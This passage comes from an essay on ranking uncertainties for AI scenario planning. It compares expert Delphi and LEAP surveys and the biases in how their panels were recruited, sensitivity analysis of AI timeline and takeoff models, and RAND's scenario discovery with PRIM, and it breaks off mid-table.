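Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, started from a much wider list. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. About four-fifths completed all three rounds. They gave three kinds of rating:

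- For **severity**, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming cost-effective ones.
- For **vulnerability**, they rated how badly each risk could affect seven kinds of actor, such as AI developers and the public, and 14 sectors of the economy.
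- For **responsibility**, they rated how far each actor should address the risk, could address it and contributes to it, all in a single score.

Saeri and colleagues counted a vulnerability or responsibility rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent matched it exactly. The experts agreed most often at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, as the most responsible.

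Most experts expected substantial harm but disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without a track record, such as misaligned AI and the centralisation of power, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without new safeguards was at least 10 per cent. The five most severe risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

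The choice of raters affected the order further down the list. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three main concerns, but twentieth when only those who knew about each risk rated its severity. The two questions differ, so the panel's make-up may not explain the whole change, but a team taking the top ten as candidate axes would include overreliance if it used the first ranking and drop it if it used the second.

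Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk. They describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, or about what ought to happen. For example, if AI agents running on a cloud company's computers cause damage by interacting, whether the company shares the blame depends partly on how much weight someone gives to remote causes, and more data won't settle that.

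A normative disagreement makes a poor axis because no signpost can show which side is right. A scenario team could replace it with a factual question, such as whether the law will hold cloud companies liable, or use the disagreement to judge the finished scenarios. The study's responsibility scores are hard to use for either purpose because two of the three things they combine, what an actor can do and what it contributes to, are largely matters of fact. One expert might give the cloud company a low score because it could do little, and another because it shouldn't have to do anything.

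Showing participants the group's answers between rounds may also remove cruxes, because participants may learn something or just defer to the majority. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't eliminate it, so a team looking for disagreements should keep the first-round answers as well as the last.

Recruitment probably raised the estimates of harm. The organisers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 apparently came through an open self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, especially about their own specialities.

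### A panel that measures its own skew

FRI designed LEAP so that it could check for this problem. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) first listed people policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. They invited people from these lists and let them recommend others. By the third survey, 339 experts had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

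Murphy and colleagues used the lists to compare the people they invited with those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will improve the world most, made up 14 per cent of invitees and 28 per cent of respondents. The definition of such ties is broad and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff at the leading AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of invitees and 8 per cent of respondents. If the people added later are ignored, those with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees, and laboratory staff about 0.4 times as likely.

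Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, a polling method that adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches the target population on several traits at once. If ties to effective altruism were the only trait, each respondent with such ties would get a weight of 0.5 and every other respondent about 1.2. Murphy and colleagues also weighted by age, experience, gender, continent, education and laboratory employment, and gave the four professions equal weight. The share of respondents with ties to effective altruism fell to 12 per cent, and the aggregate forecasts barely changed.

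That is good evidence that the panel's typical forecasts don't depend on its mix of experts, but weaker evidence about cruxes, because a view can be important to a minority without moving the average. Raking also assumes that laboratory staff who respond resemble those who don't.

The four professions gave similar forecasts, which suggests that disagreement lies mostly within professions. Field's professions differed more, but Field asked about safety instead of progress and put safety researchers in a separate group. Larger differences appeared between experts, superforecasters and the public. In the 2025 surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of US working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10 per cent. Superforecasters generally expected slightly less progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked about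 AI's long-run effects in April and May 2026, and FRI asked about major risks in the survey that followed:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI's overall effect on the US to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
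| Share expecting AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

A team that compared experts with superforecasters would find a wide gap over relationships and almost none over problem-solving, but would find the reverse if it compared experts with the public. The public also gave the lowest chance of a major harmful event but had the least favourable view of AI overall, so its worries are probably about something else. The label "superforecaster" doesn't reliably identify a camp, since superforecasters were the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration but here expected AI to complete longer software tasks sooner than experts did and thought a harmful event more likely.

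The LEAP and Delphi panels also gave very different answers to roughly comparable questions. The median LEAP expert thought that if the harmful event in the table happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62 per cent gives about a 15 per cent chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave an average chance of 21.5 per cent to catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. A few alarmed people can pull up an average, and the Delphi threshold also included harms such as the collapse of democracy, but the Delphi panel of risk specialists was probably also more worried to begin with.

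One LEAP question also had a wording problem. It asked for the chance that panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks their colleagues will deny it should give "rapid" a low probability, so the responses mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about other experts. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the panel, the institute revised its report after a critic pointed out an error related to this kind of framing.

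### Camps chosen for disagreeing

FRI recruited the concerned side of the adversarial collaboration through referrals from the study's funder and from the effective altruism community. It chose the sceptics because they had given low estimates in the earlier tournament. This is sensible for a study of why people disagree, since 22 randomly chosen experts might have included few people at either extreme. But the distance between the camps resulted from this design, so it doesn't measure how divided the field is. The median LEAP expert, at 2 to 10 per cent on a looser definition of catastrophe, would have fallen between them.

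The selection also affected which disagreements looked largest. FRI sorted people by their estimates of the risk of extinction or existential catastrophe, so the cruxes it found are those that separate people with high estimates from people with low ones. Two people who both put the risk at 1 per cent but strongly disagree about whether AI will concentrate political power would have been in the same camp, if FRI had invited them.

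FRI's study probably left out some kinds of sceptic. Its sceptics mostly expected powerful AI by 2100, whereas 42 per cent of Field's participants thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 per cent agreed that existing methods can produce it. If FRI had recruited its sceptics from NeurIPS instead of a forecasting tournament, the adequacy of today's methods might have ranked much higher among the cruxes.

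Recruiting the concerned side through one community is also a problem because people who read the same authors and discuss AI with one another tend to share vocabulary and defer to the same experts. One of the concerned group's highest-scoring questions was whether named alignment researchers would change their minds. Eleven people who take their view from a few researchers provide less evidence than 11 who reached it separately, but the scoring counts them all equally.

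### The same cruxes with a different mix

An invented panel of 20 experts shows how much the mix can matter. Each member belongs to a worried or a sceptical camp, and members of the same camp give identical POM scores, with the risk of catastrophe as the ultimate question.

| Crux | Worried member | Sceptical member | Mean, 10 worried and 10 sceptical | Mean, 16 worried and 4 sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
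| Researchers solve alignment | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Firms adopt AI quickly | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| AI causes a deadly accident | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

When the panel has equal numbers of worried members and sceptics, the accident ranks first and alignment last. With four worried members to each sceptic, the order reverses, although nobody has changed their mind. All three cruxes tie at 12 worried members to 8 sceptics, so even one person joining or leaving could decide the ranking. Using the median wouldn't help, because at four to one it equals the worried camp's score whatever the sceptics say.

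The size of a disagreement also depends on the mix of experts. Suppose worried experts give one event an 80 per cent chance and sceptics give it 20. For a second event, half the worried experts say 80 per cent, the other half say 20, and every sceptic says 50. With equal numbers of worried experts and sceptics, the spread of the forecasts, measured by standard deviation, is 30 points for the first event and 21 for the second. If the worried experts outnumber the sceptics four to one, the spread is 24 points for the first and 27 for the second, so the largest disagreement is now among the worried experts.

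Small changes in the mix of experts need not matter. If the worried camp's share of this panel rose from 14 to 28 per cent, the accident would still rank first and alignment last. The share of people with ties to effective altruism rose by the same amount between LEAP's invitations and its responses.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to report the ranking separately for each group, as FRI did for its two camps. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Readers can then see which cruxes depend on the mix of experts and apply their own mix. The separate rankings will be less precise, since some groups will be as small as Field's seven safety researchers. The team still has to choose its axes. In the invented example, the speed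 of adoption matters equally to both camps, while a grid crossing alignment with accidents would give each camp the axis it cares about most.

Organisers can also recruit experts from more disciplines and regions. Sarma and colleagues recommend including econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and people who study complex systems, because current forecasting relies on a narrow set of perspectives. LEAP's four professions made similar forecasts, which is a reason to expect modest gains from adding disciplines, although most of its experts already work on AI or its effects. Geography may matter more, but neither panel is well suited to testing this, since North Americans made up about 60 per cent of LEAP's target population and 79 per cent of the Delphi experts came from Europe or North America.

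Surveying a wide range of experts is expensive. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a year of monthly surveys, so fees for 339 experts could reach about $680,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* announces a grant of $1,071,000 over two years towards the panel, as part of the foundation's work on risks from advanced AI. Few scenario teams have that much money, and those that do may get it from a funder with its own view of the risk. Organisers can limit the funder's influence by keeping it out of the selection of participants and publishing how they were chosen.

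Panels of affected people would address a different gap. The Delphi experts judged the public to be among the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the panel consisted of specialists. LEAP's public sample is a partial substitute, though it covers only the United States and includes many people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies. A panel of call-centre workers or benefit claimants, for example, could name harms that experts overlook and say which outcomes they would find unacceptable. This would be more useful for the normative questions than for forecasting technical progress. Organisers would also have to explain the subject, and the briefing could pass on their own list of cruxes. They could reduce that risk by asking for concerns before the briefing.

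The newest remedy is to simulate the panel. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single language model play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required a consensus on each item. The model chose 15 uncertain factors with three possible states each and scored how each state would help or hinder the others. The full transcripts, more than 250,000 words long, let readers trace each choice, which few human workshops allow.

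Ross and Ross criticise human panels for being small and hand-picked, and for letting dominant members settle questions and leaving dissent unrecorded. A simulated panel is still small and hand-picked, because whoever writes the prompt chooses its five experts. All five also come from one model, so their arguments may reflect what that model has learned more than what German engineers and regulators would dispute. Ross and Ross mention using several models instead, but those may share blind spots too.

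A simulated panel is more useful for testing a survey's design than for replacing human experts. A team could run the same exercise with a panel split evenly and one split four to one, or with two wordings of each question, and see which cruxes changed rank. It could then spend its budget for human experts on checking those cruxes.

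## Sensitivity analysis of AI timeline and takeoff models

A scenario team can also rank uncertainties without polling anyone, by using sensitivity analysis. An analyst builds a model that calculates an output, such as the year when AI can do all AI research, from inputs such as the growth of computing power. The analyst then varies the inputs and ranks them by how much the output changes. The highest-ranked inputs are candidates for axes, whether or not experts disagree about them.

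Sensitivity analysis avoids some problems of panels, because nobody has to predict how their own beliefs would change, and anyone can rerun the model with different assumptions. But somebody still has to write the equations and decide how far each input could plausibly vary, and both choices affect the ranking.

### One input at a time

The simplest test moves one input from a low value to a high one, holds the others at their best guesses and records the change in the output. The analyst then repeats this for each of the other inputs. Suppose AI has to cross a gap in capability before it reaches some threshold, and it improves at a steady rate:

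years to threshold = gap ÷ growth

The gap and yearly growth are both measured in factors of ten of computing power. If the best guesses are a gap of 4 and growth of 1 a year, AI reaches the threshold in four years. The table shows the effect of varying growth over one range and the gap over two, one wide and one narrow.

| Input varied | Range | Years to threshold | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, wide range | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 4 years |
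| Growth | 0.8 to 1.25 | 5 to 3.2 | 1.8 years |
| Gap, narrow range | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 1 year |

Narrowing the range for the gap makes growth rank first instead of the gap, although the equation and the range for growth stay the same.

The ranking therefore reflects both how strongly an input affects the model's output and how uncertain the analyst thinks the input is. This suits the choice of axes, because an input whose value everyone knows can't distinguish one scenario from another, however strong its effect. But modellers often choose the input ranges themselves. A scenario team could instead use the spread of a panel's estimates, although the ranking would then depend on who was on the panel.

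### Varying everything at once

A one-at-a-time test explores only the neighbourhood of the best guesses. Variance-based methods vary all the inputs together over many runs and divide up the variance of the output, a measure of how widely the results spread. The usual measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index of an input X is:

S(X) = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

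Y is the output, and E[Y | X] is its average when X is fixed and everything else varies. The index is the share of the variance in Y that an analyst could expect to remove by learning X. It resembles FRI's VOI, but uses a model instead of a forecaster and variance instead of entropy.

To calculate each input's index in the toy model, suppose each input takes one of its two extreme values with equal chance, independently of the other. With the wide range for the gap, the four possible answers are 1.6, 2.5, 4.8 and 7.5 years, and their variance is 5.215. The average is 2.05 years when the gap is small and 6.15 when it is large. The variance of those two averages is 4.2025, so the gap's index is 4.2025 ÷ 5.215, or 80.6 per cent. By the same method, growth's index is 15.5 per cent.

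The remaining 3.9 per cent comes from the interaction between the gap and the growth rate. An extra factor of ten in the gap adds 1.25 years when growth is slow and 0.8 years when it is fast, and neither first-order index includes that difference.

Interactions can be much larger. Suppose AGI will arrive in 10 years if private companies build it. If the government takes over AI research, AGI will arrive in 6 years with an arms race and 14 without one. A takeover and an arms race are independent, and each has a 50% chance. The average is 10 years with or without a takeover, so the takeover's first-order index is zero. An analyst who used only that index would drop the takeover, although it changes the arrival date by four years whether or not there is an arms race.

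The total-order index corrects this by counting an input's interactions as well:

T(X) = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) ÷ Var(Y)

The variance of the four outcomes is 8. The average outcome is 8 or 12 years, depending on whether there is an arms race. These two averages have a variance of 4, so the takeover's total index is 1 − 4 ÷ 8, or 50 per cent. A team that plans to cross two axes should look at both indices, because a grid is most informative when the effect of one axis depends on the other.

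These formulas assume that the inputs are independent. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, the first-order index of one includes some of the other's effect.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

The toy equation is also the starting point for the much larger model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

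The gap is how much more "effective compute" developers would need to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software, so an algorithm that needs half as much computation counts as a doubling. Davidson's best guess for the gap was four factors of ten, with anything from one to eight plausible. He then estimated the length of takeoff in stages:

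| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Gap of 4 ÷ growth of 0.5 a year | 8 years |
| Simulation with more bottlenecks, but no help from AI | 12 years |
| The same simulation, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

Even in the simplest version, growth slows partway through the gap. Developers can cross the first part quickly by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for one training run, but then they have to wait for better chips, better software and more spending. Halving the gap would therefore cut the time needed to cross it from eight years to two or three.

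Davidson tested the importance of each input by moving it from a "conservative" value, which slows takeoff, to an "aggressive" one, with the rest held fixed. He ranked seven inputs by their effect on takeoff speed:

1. The effective compute needed to train AGI
2. The gap in effective compute between 20 and 100 per cent automation
3. How much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles
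4. How much software improves for each doubling of research spending
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How far the tasks AI can't yet do hold up research
7. How far developers can replace a larger training run by letting the AI think for longer

The compute needed for AGI affects takeoff in two ways. If AGI takes little compute to train, the gap can't be large, because it can't exceed the distance between today's systems and AGI. The largest training run will also use only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so the compute used for training can increase rapidly. A test that varies the compute needed for AGI but holds the gap fixed captures only the second effect.

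Varying the training requirement and the gap independently can produce impossible futures, since a low requirement combined with a wide gap implies that AI can already automate much of the economy. In his simulations, Davidson correlated the two inputs and redrew most of the others whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 factors of ten.

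Epoch AI, a research institute, coded the model and ran the simulations, but its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the test of the inputs as "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one expert reviewer of the report thought that the gap was probably the most important input and that the ranking could mislead. The reviewer asked for each input's effect averaged over the possible values of the others, and for the effects of pairs of inputs, which is roughly what Sobol indices measure.

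Davidson gives an example of why pairs of parameters matter. He thought that avoiding AGI until after 2060 would probably require both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap. If the gap were wide, AI systems would become useful long before AGI and speed up the research needed to build it, even with a high requirement.

The gap is difficult to use as an axis because it affects both when AGI arrives and how fast takeoff is. If the compute needed for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap means a slower takeoff but an earlier AGI. Lowering the compute needed for AGI, however, tends to make AGI arrive earlier and takeoff faster. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement by five factors of ten, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. A team that crosses "early or late AGI" with "fast or slow takeoff" can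 therefore get all four combinations, but they result from different inputs.

The main objection to the ranking concerns the evidence behind the ranges. Davidson estimated the size of the gap partly by comparing language models of different sizes, which suggested about five factors of ten, and human brains with animal brains, which suggested about two. The reviewer argued that several of these figures were lower limits, so Davidson should have relied on the highest of them instead of something like an average. The reviewer also argued that progress within one skill is weak evidence of the gap's size, which depends on the difference between the easiest economically useful tasks and the hardest.

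Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have already changed a great deal. Davidson thought AGI might arrive two to five years earlier if software progressed faster than he had assumed. According to a later post from the AI Futures Project, his settings gave 2040, while the same model with newer data on software and computing power gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Planners could have tracked, year by year, the inputs that turned out to be wrong.

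### The AI Futures Project's model

That post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), presents the project's own model, which replaced the ones behind its scenario *AI 2027*. It sets the amount of progress needed by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The model has three stages:

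- In the first, AI progresses until it can replace a company's entire coding staff. The project calls such a system an Automated Coder.
- In the second, AI acquires the "research taste" of the best human researchers, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
- In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The date of the Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that this input, one of 33, could change the date from 2028 to 2049. The time horizon required for the Automated Coder is also uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asks whether one month would be enough, or whether an AI would need to complete tasks that take 100 years.

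A rough calculation shows how the two uncertainties interact. Suppose the horizon is three hours today and the next doubling takes four months. At 2,000 working hours a year, a horizon of one month of work is about six doublings away, and a century of work is about 16. The table shows the time to reach each, ignoring any speedup from AI itself.

| Each doubling takes | One month of work | 100 years of work |
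|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent less time than the last | 19 months | 33 months |
| The same time as the last | 24 months | 64 months |
| 10 per cent more time than the last | 31 months | 144 months |

The pattern of doublings changes the answer by one year if the threshold is a month, but by more than nine years if it is a century. A one-at-a-time test could therefore rank the pattern low or high, depending on which threshold the analyst holds fixed.

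Kokotajlo ran such a test on his own forecast, which put the Automated Coder in 2029. When he replaced the accelerating trend with a steady one and held everything else fixed, the date moved to 2034. With a steady trend at the faster recent rate, in which the horizon doubles about every four months, the date was 2030. He doubted that he should have held everything else fixed, because changing the trend also changes what a given horizon means.

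The later stages depend mainly on research taste. The speed of the second stage depends on how much automated coding accelerates research, how good the AI's taste is when that stage begins and how quickly that taste improves. The third stage depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose the first doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes a year, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The next nine doublings take just over two years if b is 0.7 and about 25 years if b is 1.2. The project's median estimate of b is 1.2 if better taste is the only source of progress, but 38 per cent of its simulations have a b below 1. Takeoff is faster in the full model because computing power also grows. Still, a small change in b around 1 can determine whether takeoff accelerates or slows down, so testing only values well above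 1 would miss how much b matters.

The *AI 2027* takeoff model had a b of 0.7. The project attributes most of the change to a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. It based that estimate on how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures, but the comparison is strained because few of those measures test skills that resemble choosing experiments.

### A simpler model and a broader one

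Kwa objected that the AI Futures model has so many inputs that it is hard to understand and sensitive to its assumptions. His own model has eight inputs and doesn't use the time horizon. It estimates when AI will be able to do 99 per cent of AI research and development, with a median of 2032. He varied each input while letting the others range over their possible values, which is closer to what Davidson's reviewer had asked for.

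The two inputs with by far the most effect were how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much effective compute must increase for AI to automate more tasks. Kwa estimates that AI would need a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute (a natural logarithm of 1.5 to 4.2) to go from automating 50 per cent of research tasks to 73 per cent.

Kwa's model can also be reduced to a gap divided by a growth rate. In it, AI that can do 99 per cent of the research needs between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute as AI that can do half of it. Kwa assumes that software efficiency improves fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At that rate, AI would go from doing half of the research to doing 99 per cent in between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa puts the share in January 2026 at between 25 and 50 per cent, so the wait from then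 could be somewhat longer. The simulations also include the help that AI gives to research and the slower growth of computing power after 2029, which this calculation leaves out.

Each of the two main inputs has a limited effect alone. If software progress becomes harder at nearly the fastest rate Kwa considers, the median date is 2034, and slow automation delays the date to 2036 only near the top of its range. He concludes that a date after 2036 would require both. A set of scenarios with an axis for only one of these inputs would therefore probably leave out late AI.

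The share of progress that comes from human or AI labour rather than computing power had little effect, because labour and computing power both grow quickly in the model. This result is useful because economists dispute how far machines can substitute for labour.

Kwa takes the similarity between his results and the AI Futures Project's as evidence that the conclusions hold in a simpler model. However, he built the model in about 15 hours, and the two sets of results aren't independent because he took his ranges from other timeline models and from asking around.

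Epoch AI's GATE is broader than either model. It represents companies earning money from automation and reinvesting it in chip factories. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general pattern of automation, but warns that optimisation errors make its predictions unreliable for certain ranges of the inputs. This is a particular problem for sensitivity analysis, which uses extreme values. An input could rank as the most influential because the software failed to find the right solution at one end of its range.

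In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, the reviewer couldn't tell how much difference many of the model's features made, for example whether including the computing power used to run AI systems mattered at all. A sensitivity ranking should show this. He also suspected that he disagreed with the equations themselves and couldn't express his view by adjusting the inputs.

### Do models and people point to the same questions?

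The inputs that matter most in these models can be compared with the disputes in RAND's list of cruxes, the MTAIR diagram and FRI's exercises.

| Influential input | Model | Closest dispute among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Davidson | Whether scaling current methods is enough (RAND) |
| Gap between partial and full automation | Davidson | Whether AI capability will jump around the human level (MTAIR) |
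| How quickly software progress gets harder | Davidson; METR | How hard intelligence is to improve (MTAIR) |
| Pattern of time-horizon doublings | AI Futures Project | Whether benchmark results reflect general ability (RAND) |
| Benefit of adding more researchers | Davidson | None among RAND's cruxes or FRI's top questions |

The third row has the best support as an axis. A literature review, Davidson's test and Kwa's test all support it, and the MTAIR team had recorded well-known people on opposite sides. These sources are not fully independent, since Davidson describes his framework as putting numbers on an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, whose arguments also shaped the MTAIR diagram. The tests still add support, because an idea can be prominent in the literature and have little effect in a model, as the dispute over labour and computing power shows.

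A panel could miss the question in the last row, for example, because public commentators rarely disagree about whether doubling the number of researchers nearly doubles progress or barely increases it. This technical question matters a great deal if AI systems can supply millions of extra researchers, so a team could add it to the ones it puts to a panel.

Some important disputes don't correspond to any input in these models. Sarma and colleagues' diffusion crux is about how quickly firms adopt AI, but Davidson's main results ignore delays between developing an AI system and deploying it, and the AI Futures model tracks AI research inside a leading company. Neither model includes the main dispute between FRI's camps, which is whether humanity would recover from serious harm. A team that relied only on sensitivity analysis would choose axes about the speed of technical progress, because that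 is what the models calculate.

### What varying the inputs can't test

Every test of this kind keeps the equations fixed, and the equations may be the most disputed part. Davidson assumes that some amount of computing power would be enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. People at the sceptical end of RAND's archetypes reject that assumption. They can enter an enormous training requirement, but the model would still assume that those methods would work with enough computing power.

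Davidson's reviewer also questioned the rule that software and hardware multiply. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over an older design as computing power increased. The reviewer calculated that if this pattern held all the way to AGI, Davidson's rule would underestimate the benefit of a single such advance by a factor of about 150. Testing different sizes for the gap would not reveal this problem.

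The AI Futures Project has published an unusually direct measure of how much the equations matter. With median settings, its *AI 2027* model gave a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027, and its new model gives December 2031. The project estimates what caused the five-year delay:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI research assistance before full automation | About 2 years |
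| Including the computing power needed for experiments | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year |

The first change came mainly from correcting the equations. The old model left out diminishing returns to research and had a bug in how it estimated AI's contribution. Corrections to the model's structure, including those in the second row, therefore account for about three of the five years. Kokotajlo says that for takeoff, too, disputes about how to model it currently matter more than evidence about particular inputs.

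A team can test how much a model's structure matters by treating the choice of equations as another input. It could run Davidson's, Kwa's and the AI Futures Project's models with the same data and compare how much the forecasts differ between models with how much they vary within each. This would cover only structures that somebody has already built.

The ranking of inputs also depends on the output chosen. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast AI changes the world. Abilities could grow quickly while the world changed slowly if regulation or safety concerns kept very capable systems out of the economy for decades. An analyst who ranked inputs by their effect on economic growth would therefore need to include regulation and adoption, which might well rank first. A ministry might not want a date, and could instead look for the conditions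 under which its plan would fail.

Davidson also lists outcomes his framework can't forecast, such as whether an AI would be superhuman at deception or would kill everyone if its goals were misaligned. He adjusted his final estimates by hand for some omissions, adding about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly in case progress comes in jumps. He made no adjustment for an unusually large effort to slow AI down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of caution. Kwa's claim that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 likewise excludes a deliberate slowdown.

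Companies did pause some of their AI training in 2026, so this is a serious omission for scenario writers. A model with no input for governance gives governance no influence on the result, whatever its influence in the world. Adding one can change the ranking at once. Suppose the toy equation becomes:

years to threshold = gap ÷ growth + pause

If governments might delay AI by zero to five years, the pause has a swing of five years and ranks above the gap, even with the wide range.

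## Scenario discovery in robust decision making

For a ministry that already has a plan, knowing the conditions under which the plan would fail is more useful than a date for AGI. Robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed, identifies those conditions. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common, a search RAND calls scenario discovery. The few conditions that characterize the failures become the scenario axes.

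### Starting from the plan

Most policy analysis instead goes from a forecast to a choice. Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, calls this order "predict-then-act" and thinks it works well when the people involved agree about the problem and the evidence. He and his RAND colleagues use robust decision making for what they call deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely different conditions are. AI policy fits that description, since experts dispute both the models and the numbers that go into them.

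The reversed order helps because people who disagree about how likely a future is can still agree that a plan would fail in it. Suppose a worried researcher gives the sudden release of many powerful AI models a 40 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 2 per cent. Both might accept that a regulator with 30 inspectors could not cope with it. The analysts can put off the argument about probabilities until they know which probabilities affect the choice of plan.

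RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. Analysts and decision-makers agree on the plan, the goals and the uncertainties, run the simulations, look for clusters of failures, and weigh the tradeoffs of guarding against them. Any new plan that results goes through the cycle again.

RAND first sorts the parts of a problem under four letters, which the introductory post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* explains. X stands for uncertainties outside the planner's control, L for the policy levers within it, R for the relations that connect them (the model), and M for the measures of success. The same factor, such as the concentration of AI development, can be a lever for one planner and an uncertainty for another.

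### Trimming the futures down to a box

Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, used the idea on water management in California, and Ben Bryant and Lempert developed it further in 2010. The search has three stages:

1. **Sample the futures.** The analysts choose a range for each uncertain input and draw combinations spread across all the ranges. The usual technique is Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 runs, it divides each input's range into 100 equal slices and uses every slice exactly once.
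2. **Set a failure threshold.** They simulate the plan in each sampled future and mark as a failure every run that misses a stated goal.
3. **Find a box.** An algorithm looks for ranges of a few inputs that contain most of the failures and little else. The usual choice is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which begins with all the futures and trims away a thin slice at a time.

Analysts judge a box in three ways. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box, and analysts usually judge it by how few inputs the box limits.

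In an invented example, a regulator plans to train enough inspectors to test every new frontier model before release, and the plan fails if models wait more than three months on average. The uncertain inputs are how often companies release models, how many companies there are and how many inspectors quit each year. Analysts simulate 100 futures, and the plan fails in 20 of them. Before trimming, the box has no limits on any input and holds all 100 futures, so its coverage is 100 per cent and its density is 20 per cent.

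PRIM then compares six possible cuts, one from the low end and one from the high end of each input, and makes the cut that leaves the highest density. Suppose each slice holds a tenth of the futures and the ten with the slowest releases include no failures. Removing them leaves 20 failures in 90 futures, a density of 22 per cent, without reducing coverage. The method is "patient" because it takes small slices. One large early cut could remove failures that a series of small ones would have kept.

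After more cuts, the box contains only futures with frequent releases and many companies. It has 25 futures, 16 of them failures, so its coverage is 16 ÷ 20, or 80 per cent, and its density is 16 ÷ 25, or 64 per cent. The next cut removes the three futures in the box with the slowest releases, and one of the three is a failure:

| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
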